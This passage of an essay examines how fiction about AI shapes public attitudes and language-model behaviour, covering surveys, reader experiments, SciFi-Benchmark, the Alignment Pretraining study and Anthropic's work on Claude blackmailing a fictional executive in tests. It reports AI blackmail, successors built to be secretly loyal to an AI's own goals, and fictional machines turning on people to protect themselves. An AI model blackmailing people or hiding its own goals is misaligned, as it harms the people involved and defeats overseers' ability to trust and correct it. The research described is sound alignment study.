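| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to one another | Culture citizens can have nearly anything they ask for, but still compete for seats at the same concert. |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people | The Culture brings down Azad. The Blight conquers the civilisation that woke it. |

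In this scheme, each hope can turn into its matching fear when people lose control of the machines. A machine that wins wars gives its owners dominance, but it may lead an uprising if they lose control of it. *A Fire Upon the Deep* fits well, since the researchers expect to be able to switch off whatever they find. The Culture fits less well, because its people have all four hopes fulfilled although they don't control the Minds. Banks's admirers could call it a counterexample. Critics who see the citizens as pets would reply that they are already obsolete and don't mind.

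The scheme also barely covers ownership, even though a perfectly controlled robot can bring ease to its owner while making the worker it replaces obsolete.

Cave and Dihal argue that ideas about AI in stories can influence how people develop, use and regulate it, even when those ideas have little to do with the real technology. This claim is plausible, but classifying stories can't test it because classification doesn't measure what readers took from them.

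### What the British public had heard

For *Scary Robots*, also published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the sample to represent the population of the United Kingdom. They described each of the eight ideas in a sentence and asked respondents whether they had heard of it, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true. Respondents rated their feelings and the likelihood on ten-point scales. The table counts the three lowest scores as "concerned" and the three highest as "excited" or "likely".

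| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Even ease excited fewer than a third, and the survey's version was modest: people could ask computers to do more tasks for them, but nobody had to imagine giving up work or money. The survey presented gratification as a "perfect friend" who would always listen, and nearly three times as many people found this worrying as exciting. Many of Banks's readers would presumably love to have a drone as a friend, but they have read hundreds of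 pages about what the drones are like.

The survey shows that people knew these ideas, but it can't show that they got them from fiction. Respondents were asked whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, so their answers don't separate films from newspapers or friends. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction in their own words. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title might easily bring it to mind for anyone describing artificial intelligence.

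Other results are mixed. More men than women had heard of the uprising idea (48% against 39%), which Cave and colleagues thought might be because science fiction was long aimed at adolescent boys. But people with higher incomes and more education were also more likely to have heard of it, even though tabloid newspapers regularly illustrate AI news with the robot from *The Terminator*. Almost 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and this did not depend on which of the eight ideas they knew. If stories about unstoppable machines made people feel helpless, those who knew such stories should have felt more helpless than the rest.

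American surveys have found similar unease since then. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Pew survey the year before, only 21% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the American economy over the next twenty years, compared with 69% of the AI experts surveyed. The economic question is closer to the subject of abundance, but a positive effect on the economy is far less than a world in which nobody goes without. Respondents could also expect AI to produce enormous wealth but still give a negative answer because they thought other people would own it.

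### Experiments on readers

To show that a story changed people's expectations, researchers have to decide at random who reads it. Martina Mara and Markus Appel did this in a field experiment published in 2015. Seventy-five people met Telenoid, a pale, remote-controlled robot with a human face and stumps instead of limbs. Beforehand, some read a science fiction story, some read a factual leaflet about the robot, and some read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than those who read the leaflet or nothing.

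The experiment was small. If each group had about 25 people, the usual formula gives the size of difference between two groups that it had an 80% chance of detecting:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations

That difference is large enough to put the average person in one group above about 79% of the people in the other. But small experiments can miss real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they detect. People also rated the robot during the same visit, so the result can't show how long the effect lasted. How eerie a robot seems is also a very different question from whether a superintelligence would look after people.

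Fiction can have lasting effects on beliefs about other subjects. In 2007, Appel and Tobias Richter reported an experiment in which 81 students read a story, some in a version that contained false claims about the real world. The claims influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading, perhaps because people remember a claim for longer than they remember that it came from a story. If stories about AI work the same way, surveying people as they leave the cinema would underestimate the effect. The effect may differ for AI stories, though, because a false claim about health is easier to absorb than a whole outlook on the future.

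A one-sentence description may be enough to change how people see a particular AI. In a study published in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a chatbot. They told some that it cared about its users, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. Afterwards, 88% of the first group believed it was caring, but only 44% of the second believed it was manipulative. This is good evidence that expectations affect how people interpret an AI, but only indirect evidence about fiction, because the researchers presented the descriptions as true.

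### Why viewing habits prove less

Other studies compare people who already watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older Americans and reported in 2016 that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The two results are compatible, because someone can like robots and still oppose arming them.

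Neither result shows that the films changed anyone's mind. Suppose that films have no effect at all, and that 70% of technology enthusiasts are hopeful about AI but only 30% of everyone else. Take 100 people of each kind, and let 80 of the enthusiasts and 20 of the others watch science fiction:

Hopeful viewers: 80 × 70% + 20 × 30% = 62 out of 100

Hopeful non-viewers: 20 × 70% + 80 × 30% = 38 out of 100

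Viewers are 24 percentage points more hopeful, although in this example the films had no effect. Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm if they measure it, but viewers may also differ in ways the researchers didn't think to measure.

Young and Carpenter randomised only whether people answered questions about films before or after the questions about weapons. Reminding people of the films seemed to make heavy viewers more opposed to the weapons. This tests the effect of remembering a film during a survey, not the effect of having seen it.

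Claims about how researchers' reading influences them are often just as hard to test. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler said that stories by and for young white men directly influence AI researchers and their work. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's accounts of its own origins probably owe most to mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English, but neither source measures the influence.

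In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers and found the term "science fiction", or a variant, in 83. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as a film category in a recommendation system. The remaining 52 make up about 0.9% of the papers. The search would have missed a paper that discussed *The Terminator* without calling it science fiction, and researchers may not cite everything that inspires them. One paper with an unusually large number of mentions records a 1992 panel discussion whose speakers included Vinge.

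### A test built from science fiction

Stories could also affect AI more directly. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, including novels, film summaries and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. When somebody tells the model that it is an AI, it may behave as AIs do in that text.

In *SciFi-Benchmark* (March 2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani compared a current model's choices with those of fictional machines. They asked a language model to recall moments in 824 works when a robot or AI made an important decision. The works included films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. The model turned these moments into 9,056 questions, each with several possible answers. In one, the computer HAL 9000 has to decide whether to let an astronaut back into the spaceship.

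People then labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions as acceptable or not. By these labels, the fictional machines acted acceptably 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini model agreed with the labels 79.4% of the time, and this rose to 95.8% when its instructions included a "constitution", a list of rules that a model had written after considering other science fiction scenes.

The gap between 21.2% and 79.4% makes modern AI look better than it should. Writers need machines to cause trouble, so the scenes contain an unusual number of bad decisions. The researchers scored each fictional machine only on what it did, but scored Gemini on its judgments of a whole list of options. They also used only answers on which the human judges agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. Recognising that HAL should open the door is also easier than opening it when that would interfere with an important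 goal.

The questions don't always match the stories either. In the one about *The Terminator*, the defence network Skynet attacks people to save the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees them as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues accept such mistakes because they wanted difficult choices, not accurate plot summaries.

The constitutions show that a frightening story can produce reasonable rules, because a model can recognise what the machine did wrong. But the rules can also keep some of the story's outlook. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, led to a rule against starting violence towards humans "unless in immediate self-defense", an exception most people would not want a robot to have. These rules were instructions to a model that had already been trained, so the results don't show what a model learns from stories during training.

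### Changing what a model reads

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training similar models on different text. Each had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text after a filter removed most discussion of AI, from research papers to characters such as HAL. Others were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% extra documents, written by AI, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

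The researchers then gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable choice. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the unacceptable option. The extra documents covered situations like those in the "familiar" questions but not those in the "new" ones. The last column shows results on the familiar questions after the models had been trained as assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

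| Text the model read | Familiar questions | New questions | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The clearest result, in the bottom row, is that examples of good behaviour helped far more than removing discussion of AI did. The benefit extended to new questions and survived assistant training. The bad examples had a less consistent effect. They made almost no difference at first when they were spread throughout training, and the model ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has a clear idea of it. But bad examples at the very end of this first stage did lasting harm.

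Random guessing would pick the unacceptable option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. A model that picks the right letter in a two-option quiz might not act well when it has tools and a long task.

The experiment concerns writing about AI in general more than fiction. The added documents included science fiction passages and film summaries, but also news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. When the researchers tested stories separately, the results were disappointing. They added a kind AI to 5,219 public-domain stories, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They also tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous being that wasn't called an AI. Both sets worked much less well than the targeted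 documents. The rewritten classics were very long:

881 million tokens ÷ 5,219 stories ≈ 169,000 tokens per story

Most of those tokens described rivers, relatives and runaways instead of an AI's decisions, and the stories were also less like the test questions. The result therefore doesn't show that fiction is useless.

### Kind stories for Claude

Anthropic had more success with fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive in the company's earlier tests. They concluded that its safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

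They thought Claude had "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. The Next Web left out "most likely" in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). To test the claim, researchers would have to remove science fiction from the training text and keep everything else, including news and research about dangerous AI. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed all three.

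There is better evidence that new stories can improve a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on AI-written fiction in which an AI followed the principles in Claude's constitution. In one experiment, they added about 12,000 stories to a set of documents about the constitution, and misbehaviour fell to between a third and three-quarters of the rate with the documents alone. With a large set of documents and stories together, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described an AI handling a difficult conversation.

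These stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, compared with 169,000 for the rewritten classics, and described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. That may explain why they worked better, though Anthropic also used more capable models and different tests. The researchers aren't sure which features matter. They gave many of the AI characters good "mental health", including the ability to set boundaries and stay calm, but they accept that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

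Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training on fiction. It reduced average misbehaviour in three test scenarios from 22% to about 1%, using only 3 million tokens. All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### Whether a utopia would have the same effect

A society can have well-behaved AI without being a good society. The training studies tested only stories about well-behaved AI characters, and those stories don't cover who owns the factories or whether people enjoy having nothing to do.

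Julian Fernando and colleagues (2020) compared two popular kinds of ideal society, a green one and a "sci-fi" one with advanced technology and plenty for everyone. They reported that the green vision motivated people more to work for social change. One possible reason is that people can plant trees or join a campaign, whereas in a high-tech utopia the machines seem to do the work. If so, a novel like Banks's could make readers more hopeful about AI without making them more likely to act. But the study used short descriptions, which lack the characters and plot that make novels persuasive, so its results may be a poor guide to the effect of reading a novel.

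A Culture Mind would be an awkward example for an AI model to follow. Developers would want a model to imitate the Minds' kindness, but not their freedom to design their own successors without human approval. The drone that blackmails Gurgeh in *The Player of Games* would be a worse example. A model that copied it might learn both to care about people and to blackmail them for a good cause. It would then fail the test that Anthropic's stories helped Claude to pass.
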